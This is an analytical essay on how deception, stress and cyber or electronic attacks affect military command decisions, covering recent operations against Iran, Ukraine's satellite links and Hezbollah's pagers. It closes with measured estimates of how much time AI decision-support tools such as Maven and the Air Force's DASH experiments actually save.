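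Once the victim discovers such an attack, a silent sensor becomes less reassuring. In the general's case, the chance of attack is 0.6 percent when a trusted sensor is silent. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone has rigged the sensor to stay silent, the chance of attack is 2.6 percent, which is still low but more than four times as high. That higher risk applies every day the sensor is silent.

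An independent check could have exposed the later attack. Langner notes that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

### Fear moves the threshold for acting

Uncertainty affects the general's estimate of how likely an attack is, and fear affects how high that estimate must be before the general acts. If a needless strike does harm F, a missed attack does harm M, and a strike would fully prevent a real attack, then striking does less expected harm than not striking whenever the chance of attack exceeds F / (F + M).

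If a missed attack and a needless strike are equally bad, the general should strike when the chance of a real attack is above 50 percent. The general would then strike on a trusted alarm, which puts the chance at 84 percent, and hold fire on a suspected one, which puts it at 33 percent. If a missed attack seems three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25 percent and the general strikes on both. If a needless strike seems three times as bad, perhaps because it would start a war, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Fear can therefore lower or raise the threshold, depending on whether the general is more afraid of losing the base or of starting a war by mistake.

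Fear of being blinded makes commanders feel they have limited time to act. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a "damage limitation window", in which leaders expect cyberattacks to take away their ability to strike the enemy's weapons and so feel pressure to strike while they still can. This pressure can arise even if the weapons themselves are safe.

The same figures show when that pressure would justify skipping the second sensor. Suppose the chance of attack is 33 percent, a needless strike counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed attack counts as 3, and a general who loses communications can't strike at all. Striking now then has an expected harm of 0.67. Waiting has an expected harm of 0.06 if the check succeeds and 0.99 if the enemy cuts communications first, so waiting is better unless the chance of being cut off is above about 65 percent. But if a missed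 attack is ten times as bad as a needless strike, a 16 percent chance is enough to make striking immediately better. A general facing a possible nuclear strike could therefore decide to strike immediately without any panic, and one who exaggerates the harm of a missed attack or the chance of being cut off will do so sooner.

### Stress, time pressure and overload in the laboratory

Fear for oneself also has physical effects, such as a faster heartbeat and a rise in the hormone cortisol. Experimenters often study these effects by having volunteers hold a hand in ice water or speak in front of unfriendly judges, then offering them gambles for money.

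Studies have found conflicting effects of stress on risk-taking. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (2022) describes some studies in which stress made men take more risks and women fewer, others in which it made men more cautious, and others with no difference between the sexes. Starcke and Brand's 2016 meta-analysis of 32 studies linked stress to greater risk-taking. But in a brain-imaging experiment, *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025), volunteers who had just been stressed more often chose a certain win over a gamble with a 10 to 50 percent chance of winning.

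Larger studies suggest that any general effect of acute stress is small or absent. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, tested 120 people on two separate days and found no change in their choices. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, combined 14 results from 11 studies and found that stress did not consistently make people prefer money now to more money later. This finding counts against the common idea that frightened people take whatever they can get soonest.

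The effect of stress seems to depend on the kind of choice. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014), an experiment with 75 people, found that stress changed choices when people knew the odds, but did not change their dislike of gambles with unknown odds. A commander who suspects a feed is compromised usually doesn't know the odds. *Stress effects on framed decisions* (Pabst, Brand and Wolf, 2013) found that stress affected choices about gains and losses differently. *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* (Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues, 2016) also found a difference in a small study of 26 people, where volunteers took fewer risks two hours after stress, but only when they stood to gain.

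Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) at China's Air Force Medical University found in *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* that stressed men adjusted their risk-taking less as the odds changed. If this result holds among officers, a general under stress might respond to a 33 percent chance of attack much as to an 84 percent one.

People often gamble to avoid a certain loss, but Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann found in *Tempus Fugit* (2013) that having only seconds to choose made people more cautious about losses. Time pressure made little difference to choices about gains.

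Extra information can raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a patient's history in four instalments and asked the same 25 questions after each. Accuracy went from 26 to 28 percent, while confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent. A military staff that keeps asking for more reports may similarly become surer without becoming more accurate.

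Too many warnings can lead people to ignore them or turn them off. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) gave 30 airline pilots repeated false instructions to avoid a collision. Most of the pilots turned the collision-avoidance system down after an average of four or five instructions, so that it could no longer tell them to climb or descend. By the end, 26 of the 30 had turned it down or off, including 11 who had put it on standby. They cited workload and distraction, and the change left them less protected against a real collision.

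### How far this applies to trained staffs

Most of the stress experiments tested volunteers alone, for minutes, with small sums of money at stake. In a headquarters, the work is divided among many people who have rehearsed together and should catch some of each other's errors. They may also go for days with little sleep, and other people's lives depend on their decisions. The laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how strongly stress would affect a commander's decisions, or even in which direction.

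The pilot studies come closer, because pilots are trained and use instruments they normally trust. These studies suggest that experience helps pilots respond quickly more than it helps them work out what is wrong. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fed false navigation data to 30 student pilots. Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond, and the most advanced students took 42. The advanced students also handled the situations better and were more likely to radio for help. Yet every pilot appeared to assume at first that an instrument had failed. In the Munich experiment, the pilots under attack made more wrong turns than the others, even though they averaged more than six times as many flying hours.

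Neither study gave pilots all the help they would have on a real flight. Durieux and colleagues, for instance, left out air traffic control and backup systems. A military staff that expects deception might also suspect it sooner than these pilots did. But an officer who has only practised for equipment failures will probably look for a failure first.

### Paralysis, caution or a rushed act

The same false alarm can produce opposite reactions, even in people with the same training. Smith and colleagues also triggered a false "pull up" warning about 500 feet above the ground as their pilots came in to land. On the first approach, 20 of the 30 pilots abandoned the landing, and they generally called the decision automatic. When those 20 tried again, only one climbed away, while eight landed despite the alarm and 11 switched the system off. By then they were sure of their position and had had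 time to think. In the collision test, two pilots flew back to the airport they had come from.

People are most likely to rush into action when the deadline is short and they have a drilled response they can carry out without deliberating. The drill is often a good one. If an airliner's crew climbs away from the ground because of a false alarm, the plane burns some extra fuel but little harm is done. A missile crew's drill, however, may be to fire. The pressure to act grows if commanders believe that the enemy is about to destroy their forces or cut their communications, a danger that the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has examined in nuclear crises.

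Caution is more likely when waiting is safe and a mistake would do great harm. A general whose launchers are hidden and scattered can still retaliate after a first strike, and so has reason to hold fire when an alarm is doubtful. Lindsay points out that leaders who realise their command systems are failing might back down because they expect to lose a war. In his view, it takes further assumptions to explain why confusion would lead to escalation instead.

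A commander is most likely to be paralyzed when the evidence is close to the threshold and no visible deadline forces a choice. Each further check then seems worth making, but if all the sensors share a suspect network, each check leaves the staff about as unsure as before. The general whose second alarm moves the estimate from 33 to 34 percent could use up all the time before the missiles land by checking more of these sensors.

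An attacker will rarely know which of these reactions to expect, because the reaction depends on the other side's deadlines, drills and private fears. Jamming intended to stop a general from acting could instead lead one with exposed launchers to believe this is the last chance to use them.

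## What have attacks on command achieved in recent wars?

The largest recent attempt to break an enemy's command began at 9:45 a.m. Tehran time on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's leaders, headquarters, missile bases and communications at the same time. The Americans called their part Operation Epic Fury. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in a briefing that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers", and that their attacks on Iran's communications and sensors had left it unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively" (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*).

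Caine did not say which networks, by what method or for how long. The analyst Charles Galbreath suggests in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran* that American operators would have tried to deny Iran its satellite communications, but he was reasoning from what such units usually do. Trevithick (2026) reports in *New Details On How Space Force Has Waged Electronic Warfare Against Iran* that the Space Force has since discussed its part more openly. Iran's behaviour in the first days is a better test of Caine's claim, because many governments and journalists recorded it.

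### Could Iran see, coordinate and respond?

Iran responded within two hours by firing its first missiles at Israel, according to The Aviationist (2026). By the end of the day it had launched about 20 barrages at Israel and attacked American bases in six countries, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) for 28 February. Caine said in the same briefing as his claim that American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles. His claim can therefore be true only if Iran did not respond "effectively".

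There is better evidence that Iran had trouble coordinating. Iran needs to fire many missiles at once to get through Israel's air defences, and some of its attacks in June 2025 involved up to 200. The Jerusalem Post (2026) estimated that on the first day of the new war Iran fired a dozen missiles at a time, or at most a couple of dozen. By another count, most barrages had two to four. Iran's drones did not seem timed to arrive with the missiles either. On 1 March its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were "independent" and "somewhat isolated", and that a drone attack on Oman had been "not our choice".

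Other observers thought Iran's command was still working. The Soufan Center's *Iran's Asymmetric Escalation After Khamenei* (2026) took the rapid, coordinated escalation of 1 March as proof that the regime still had firm control. The Jerusalem Post also described a much heavier attack that morning, a few hours after Iran admitted that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was dead. But the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) for 1 March counted only four barrages at Israel in 24 hours, down from 20. That count was based on public air-raid warnings, so a few large barrages could look like a collapse. The number of missiles would have settled the matter, but the Israeli military had not released it.

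Whether Iran could still detect targets is hardest to judge. American and Israeli aircraft soon operated over Tehran, and an American Reaper drone, which even fairly basic air defences can shoot down, reportedly flew over the city of Shiraz. That suggests Iran's air defences were badly weakened, but Israel had already destroyed many of them in June 2025. Iran's missile attacks don't show that its sensors were working, because air bases and ports don't move and crews can fire at coordinates they have had for years. Some of those attacks still seriously damaged the other side's sensors. General Stephen Whiting, the head of Space Command, said that key radars had been hit during the campaign, as Novelly (2026) reports in *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'*.

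### Firing without orders from Tehran

Iran had prepared for the loss of its leaders. Its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls most of its missiles, has a doctrine called mosaic defence, which a former IRGC commander introduced in 2005, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026). Each of the 31 provinces has its own headquarters and chain of command, and an analyst quoted by RFE/RL says these can keep fighting when they lose contact with the capital. Araghchi said the units were following general instructions received in advance, which is close to predelegation.

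Israel had also killed senior Iranian commanders eight months earlier, on the first day of the June 2025 war, and the disruption delayed Iran's retaliation. Araghchi put that delay at under 12 hours and said the response in 2026 came "even faster", according to Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026). He had an obvious motive to make Iran sound resilient, but Iran's missiles arrived within two hours in 2026, which supports his claim about the speed.

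The attack on Oman suggests a drawback of this arrangement. Oman had been mediating between Iran and the United States, so a government in full control of its forces would have had good reason not to attack it. Araghchi may have been disowning an attack that somebody in Tehran had ordered. If he was telling the truth, the strikes on Iran's leadership left its missiles and drones in use while making it harder for the government to choose their targets. That is a poor result for an attacker who wants the other side to stop, because units that can start firing without the government's direction may also not receive its order to cease fire.

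### Code, bombs and dead commanders

Iran's fire fell quickly. By 4 March it was launching 86 percent fewer ballistic missiles and 73 percent fewer drones than on the first day, according to Caine's figures in Carnahan (2026), *Number of Iranian ballistic missiles fired plunges*. The effect of the cyberattacks is hard to isolate because the bombing and killings began within hours of them and were aimed at many of the same organisations. The Americans struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with command posts among the priorities, and Israel struck hundreds more. By one report, the strikes killed at least 40 Iranian leaders on the first day, including Khamenei, the defence minister and the commander of the IRGC.

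Most analysts attribute the decline in Iran's missile fire mainly to the destruction of its launchers. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* estimates that Iran lost about 75 percent of its launchers and calls them the bottleneck on its fire. Kasapoğlu, in *Operation Epic Fury*, also attributes the decline largely to the hunt for launchers, and describes Iran's chain for finding and attacking targets as still intact. Cancian and Park, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, add that the breakdown of command may have contributed, especially to the initial drop, and that Iran may have been saving its remaining missiles.

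A rough calculation suggests that the loss of launchers explains only part of the fall in missile fire. Israel said it had disabled 70 percent of the launchers by the sixteenth day. Even if it had reached that figure by 4 March, which probably overstates the losses by then, the remaining 30 percent were producing 14 percent of the original fire, so each would have been firing about half as often as on the first day. Broken communications could explain the slower rate, but so could crews hiding because each launch revealed their position to aircraft, or a deliberate decision to conserve missiles.

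About four hours into the attack, Iran's government cut most of the country off from the internet. Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, points out that such a blackout makes it hard to tell whether an outage comes from the regime's own restrictions or an enemy cyberattack.

The best-described cyber operation of the campaign was much narrower than the one Caine claimed. In *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, Uren (2026) summarises *Financial Times* reporting that Israel had spent years getting into Tehran's traffic cameras and mobile networks, and used them to confirm that Khamenei was about to meet senior officials at his compound. Somebody then disrupted the mobile phones nearby so that his guards could not receive a warning. Such an attack has to work only for the few minutes when a warning would still be useful. The account comes from anonymous sources, and nobody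 has shown that a warning was on its way or that the guards could have moved him in time. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that the CIA had also passed on a human source's information about where Khamenei would be, and that the allies changed the timing of the whole operation to use it.

Bombs and killings probably did most of the lasting damage to Iran's command. Cyber operations probably helped most before and during the first strike, by finding the leaders and keeping them unaware. The public evidence doesn't rule out a larger role for the classified operations, but Caine's sentence alone is weak evidence of one.

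### Midnight Hammer

Cyber operators had a smaller role in an earlier American attack on Iran, Operation Midnight Hammer. On 22 June 2025, American bombers and submarine-launched missiles struck the nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan in less than half an hour. *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026), published by The Record, cites several unnamed officials who said a cyberattack had helped to stop Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles at the American aircraft.

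The officials said the operators attacked an "aim point", a single node such as a router or server, on a separate military system connected to the nuclear sites, rather than breaking into the defences at the sites themselves, which would have been harder. One official said military systems depend on many components working correctly, so a weakness in any of them can disrupt the whole system. The officials would not say what kind of device was attacked, and the publication withheld other details at their request.

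The operators wanted to keep Iran from firing at the bombers, and Iran does not seem to have fired. But the bombers were stealth aircraft, and Israel had been destroying Iranian air defences for more than a week. Without the cyberattack, Iran might have fired a few missiles and missed, or might never have detected the aircraft. Iran fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day, so the operation did not impair its wider command for long.

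### Viasat and Starlink

Russia attempted a broader attack on 24 February 2022, at the start of its invasion of Ukraine. Its hackers targeted KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included the Ukrainian military. They used a program called AcidRain to erase the memory of tens of thousands of modems, which cut many customers off from the satellite without damaging it. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia that May.

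Accounts of the damage to Ukrainian command have changed over time. In March 2022 Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber-defence official, spoke of a huge loss of communications at the beginning of the war. Six months later he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army had mainly used landlines and that the satellite link was a backup. *Assessing Russian Network Warfare Through the Lens of the Ukraine Conflict* (Buzhala, 2026) praises the preparation of the attack but judges that the result fell well short of it. SpaceX soon sent terminals for its Starlink satellite internet service, which restored connections much faster than Russian planners seem to have expected. Ukraine has not published what its headquarters could and could not do on the morning of the attack, so outsiders cannot identify any order that the attack delayed.

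Both armies then came to depend on Starlink, although Russian units had to get their terminals through middlemen. In early February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry began blocking terminals that were not on a Ukrainian list. Ukrainian officials reported that Russian command had broken down along parts of the front and that assaults had stopped, and Ukraine retook some ground in the south that month. The timing is consistent with the block having had these effects, but the officials had reason to exaggerate, and in the same weeks Moscow was slowing down Telegram, the messaging service many of its soldiers relied on. The episode is still the best recent example of what happens when an army loses a communications link it cannot easily replace.

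Ukraine was in a similar position that autumn. On the morning of 14 October, its soldiers began to report restrictions on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The link failed on anything moving faster than 160 kilometres an hour, according to LB.ua's *Наскільки Сили оборони України залежні від Starlink і які альтернативи є натомість* (2026), so the restriction mainly affected fast drones. Radio Svoboda's *ЗСУ скасовують операції через обмеження Starlink* reported that Ukrainian forces were cancelling operations. By the next morning, the defence ministry said the system was working again.

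Nobody has accepted responsibility for the restriction. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House, during a dispute between the American and Ukrainian presidents. The White House and SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, both deny this, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026). The restriction lasted about a day, but one soldier called the breach of trust "irreversible" in WKU Public Radio's *Ukrainian soldier says Starlink disruption has caused 'irreversible' breach in trust* (2026). A commander who thinks the link may vanish again has to plan for that every day, like the general in the earlier example who suspected a rigged sensor.

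### Pagers, phone calls and a prayer app

Some attacks are meant from the start to undermine trust. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had given its members pagers because it feared that Israel was tracking their mobile phones. On 17 September 2024 thousands of the pagers exploded almost simultaneously, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded about 3,000. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah bought them, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later acknowledged approving the operation.

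The pager attack injured many of the people who carried out Hezbollah's orders and gave the rest good reason to fear any device the organisation issued. Three days later an Israeli air strike killed several commanders of Hezbollah's elite force who were meeting in person in Beirut, and within another week Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. The commanders may have met in person because they no longer trusted their equipment, but no public evidence shows why they did, and Israeli intelligence had penetrated Hezbollah in other ways. Hezbollah also recovered some ability to fight, and on 24 November, three days before a ceasefire, it fired about 250 rockets and other projectiles at Israel.

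In June 2025 Israel tried to frighten Iranian commanders individually. The *Washington Post* obtained a recording of a call in which an Israeli operative, speaking Persian, told an Iranian general that he had 12 hours to escape with his wife and child or become a target. The operative also wanted a video of the general renouncing the regime. A person familiar with the campaign told the newspaper that more than 20 senior Iranians had received similar calls or messages. The recording is good evidence that the threats took place, but there is no sign that the general made the video. Even a general who ignored such a call would have learned that Israel had his number, and he might have changed his phone, moved house or started to suspect his colleagues without outsiders being able to tell.

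The 2026 campaign addressed a much larger audience. Shortly after the first bombs fell, users of BadeSaba, a popular Iranian prayer-time app, received a notification that "help has arrived". Another message urged soldiers to lay down their weapons or change sides if they wanted to live. Reports attribute the hack to Israel, or to Israel and the United States together, though neither has claimed it. A week later, The Spectator Australia's *Reflections on the first week of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) found no credible reports of major defections. Uren suspects the app was valuable mainly because it collected users' locations.

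Some Iranian soldiers seem to have acted out of fear. Unnamed sources told opposition media that commanders and lower ranks had stopped reporting to their bases because they expected strikes. Israeli intelligence later described missile troops as demoralised, deserting and refusing orders, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran*. Both accounts come from Iran's opponents. If they are accurate, the obvious explanation is the daily air strikes on those bases and launchers. Phone messages may have added to the fear, but nobody has found a way to separate their effect from that of the bombing.

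### Speed, intensity and control

The modest results fit political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's 2021 argument that cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one usually weakens the others. An attacker has to find flaws in a system that somebody else built and runs, and learn what will happen when they are used. This takes time, so a hurried operation tends to be weaker or less predictable. A more damaging operation affects more machines, which makes it more likely that the victim will notice early or that the damage will spread.

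Viasat fits this pattern fairly well. The attack was intense and came at the right moment, but it spread far beyond Ukraine and cut off the remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. The operation against the centrifuges at Natanz was far more controlled and took years. The cyberattack in Midnight Hammer was precise and worked on schedule, but that does not necessarily make it an exception, because an attack that can be triggered quickly may still take a long time to prepare. Caine said that the 2026 campaign had taken months, and in some cases years, to plan.

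Neslony (2026), in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow*, replies that the trade-off reflects how the United States has organised its cyber forces and need not be permanent. A retiring Air Force officer with two decades in the field, he recalls special forces needing the location of a kidnapped aid worker within 30 minutes, which was very little time for a cyber unit. He blames habits inherited from the intelligence agencies, approvals by distant officials and a shortage of talent. He writes that only dozens of the force's roughly 6,200 people can build and adapt tools during an operation, and that those few can deliver speed, intensity and control together. He proposes turning their methods into automated tools, including AI agents, for the rest of the force, and letting operators act on authority granted in advance.

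Neslony is persuasive about the delays that an organisation imposes on itself. If an approval takes three days, delegating it saves three days, whatever the target. But in Maschmeyer's theory, attackers spend much of their time learning how the enemy's system works, and Neslony concedes that high-end operations against hardened targets can still take months or years. Most of his examples involve finding a person or helping another unit, which is easier than silencing a headquarters. He also gives no figures for how often the elite operators succeed. Better tools could well shorten the preparation, but an air-defence network that nobody had penetrated before the crisis would still be hard to attack within 30 minutes.

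### How long the effects last

How long a disruption lasts depends mostly on how soon the victim finds another way to communicate. Ukraine's army had landlines on the morning its satellite modems failed. Iran's provincial commands already had instructions, so losing contact with Tehran did not stop them for even two hours. Ukraine took longer to recover from Russian jamming. According to Buzhala, the jamming disabled commercial drones near Russian positions and made missiles inaccurate in the first phase of the invasion, but software updates and different guidance methods restored much of what Ukraine had lost within weeks.

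Uren argues that the more an attacker achieves through a country's networks, the more likely the country is to shut them down, as Iran did after four hours. Bombing also makes existing intelligence less useful, because officials under attack move to bunkers and abandon the routines that the traffic cameras had recorded. American commanders say they continued cyber operations throughout the first days, and these may have achieved more than has been disclosed. But the operations with the clearest reported benefits took place at or before the opening strike.

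Physical damage lasts longer than jamming, because a destroyed launcher has to be replaced, while a jammed radio works again when the jamming stops. Even so, Iran fired 11 ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2026, two months after a ceasefire, according to OPB's *Israel and Iran exchange missile fire threatening Middle East truce* (2026). In November, Slayton's *CENTCOM launches a podcast as the war with Iran continues* (2026) still described the war as going on. Distrust may last longest, as the Ukrainian soldier's remark suggests, but there is less evidence for it than for the other effects.

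An attacker can therefore count on minutes or hours of confusion from a well-prepared cyber or electronic attack, and on days or weeks if the victim has no substitute for what it has lost. That is enough time to fly bombers past an air-defence site or kill a leader at a meeting, but it was not enough to keep Iran from fighting. An attacker gains very little from the confusion without an operation ready to exploit it.

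## How much time does AI decision support save?

When the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, its staffs used an AI decision-support system called the Maven Smart System to help choose and strike targets. Less than two weeks later, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Some steps in a strike have become that much faster, at least in experiments, but the published timings cover only a few of the many steps involved.

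### From an image to an order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites were recording far more than its analysts could review. The software company Palantir now builds the project's main product. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from one commercial satellite company.

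Suppose one of these images shows the missile launcher from the earlier example, which will drive away in 45 minutes. Maven would handle it roughly as follows.

1. The system gathers data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures for objects such as launchers, radars and ships, and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
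3. The software puts the launcher on a shared map, along with other reports from the area and the positions of friendly forces and civilians.
4. The staff rank the launcher against other targets. They can ask for a list of all missile batteries, for example, in order of importance.
5. An algorithm compares the aircraft and missile units that could hit the launcher by distance, fuel and time to strike, and proposes the best ones.
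6. Once a person approves a strike, the software sends the target data and the order to the unit. The staff then watch the result through the same feeds.

In one Army corps, the whole staff can see new detections as soon as an algorithm processes a satellite image, according to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

Much of the saving comes from automating data collection and copying, which are slow but need little judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

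Interpreting the data has changed less. Paul Damchik, a senior adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automatic target recognition had "earned its place" but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Software can find a launcher in seconds, but someone still has to work out whether its crew is preparing to fire.

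### Where language models come in

Palantir added a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. The image-recognition models still find the launcher. The language model lets an officer ask about it in plain English, looks for patterns across thousands of earlier detections and suggests courses of action. It also helps with paperwork, such as checking which intelligence the staff may share with an ally. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the model drafts legal justifications for strikes as well.

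The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from its work because the company would not drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has recruited other AI companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had added a fivefold increase. If those gains multiply, targeting would be 50 times as fast, and a 60-minute cycle would take 72 seconds. Many missiles take longer than that to reach their target, so the official was probably describing only part of the cycle.

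### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that has to deploy at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the corps's targeting team of about 20 people had matched the performance of the team that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history. The corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, where soldiers found, chose and fired at practice targets. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and programmers revised the software every 90 days or so during the series.

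This is a saving in labour, although people often cite it as evidence of speed. Even if 20 people match the performance of 2,000, each target may take as long as before.

The comparison is also loose. Probasco's team interviewed people who had worked on the system and watched one development exercise. The published account doesn't give the number of targets each team handled, how long each target took or how many were wrong. The corps was working in an exercise rather than a war, as the 2003 team was. It also had twenty years of improvements in satellites and networks, some of which would have saved labour without AI. A large saving is still plausible because much of the old work was copying, but the factor of 100 is only a rough guide.

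Army leaders want to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or leave alone. If 20 people split these decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

A small team is also more exposed if the software fails. Twenty people can't do by hand what 2,000 used to do, so an enemy may gain more by cutting off their system than it would have gained by cutting off a single system in 2003.

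### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force measured speed more directly in three 2025 experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies and a military team had a week or two to write planning tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons during a fight.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it |
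|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Work out what could be done about a target or another unit | Baseline | A seventh of the decision time, with similar error rates |
| DASH-2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some not viable |
| DASH-3 | Build full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best system |

According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the battle managers in DASH-1 worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software, they took a seventh of the time on average, but some of the improvement may have come from practising on the first scenario. Having half of them start with the software would have shown how much.

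DASH-2 produced the most striking speeds, but the software also made mistakes. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, reports an example from Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme. The software chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, so the plan would not have worked. Such mistakes are harder to catch than absurd ones because the plan looks sensible unless someone checks the weather.

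*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account by Henley, nevertheless describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Claude's remarks don't necessarily contradict this, because people also make plans that don't work. In one case, 70 percent of the software's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

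Tools from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to read one tool's output.

In DASH-3, the software had an advantage over people in quality as well as speed. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, was less enthusiastic and called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

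Some planning software is much slower. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army prototype that would help the leaders of small units by simulating a fight on the actual terrain many times until it learns a good plan. This training must finish within six hours to be useful, and Corbett has not yet tested whether the prototype saves those leaders time.

### Why 400 times faster can mean 1.4 times faster

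Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software in DASH-2 was about 400 times as fast as people. People produced three plans in 16 minutes, or one every 320 seconds, while the software produced ten in 8 seconds, or one every 0.8 seconds.

A commander who can carry out only one plan cares more about when a set of options arrives than how many it contains. The software delivered its set in 8 seconds instead of 16 minutes, 120 times as fast. The remaining factor of 3.3 comes from counting ten plans instead of three.

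In a hypothetical 60-minute cycle from sighting to strike, planning takes 16 minutes and everything else takes 44. If planning falls to 8 seconds, the cycle takes 44 minutes and 8 seconds, which is about 1.4 times as fast.

Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. If a step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Here p is 16/60 and s is 120, which gives 1.36. Even an instant planner would give 1.36, so improving this software further would save at most 8 seconds, and shortening another step would save more.

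| Version of the cycle | Length | Gain | Launcher that leaves after 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make the plans | 60 minutes | None | Missed |
| Software makes ten plans in 8 seconds | 44 minutes | 1.4 times | Hit, with less than a minute to spare |
| Staff also check each of the ten plans for a minute | 54 minutes | 1.1 times | Missed |
| No extra checks, but the capital takes 20 minutes to consent | 64 minutes instead of 80 | 1.2 times | Missed |

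If the staff spend more than about 95 seconds checking each of the ten plans, the cycle takes longer than without the software. They could check only the plan the software ranks first, but then they gain little from the other nine.

A later experiment covered more of the cycle, and the reported gain was smaller. In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three DASH tasks, so that the output of one fed the next. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a job that had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now took about a fifth or a sixth of that time (Henley 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one officer's estimate, and the team had had an extra week of practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. But for a job that includes human work, a fivefold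 or sixfold gain is more believable than a 400-fold one.

### The steps that remain

Those three tasks are only part of a strike. The remaining 44 minutes in the example include the missile's flight and decisions that the planning tools leave to people.

Someone has to check that the launcher is real and still there. A lawyer may have to judge whether it is a lawful target and whether the strike would do excessive harm to civilians. Software can draft the legal argument, but the lawyer still has to examine the facts to do the review.

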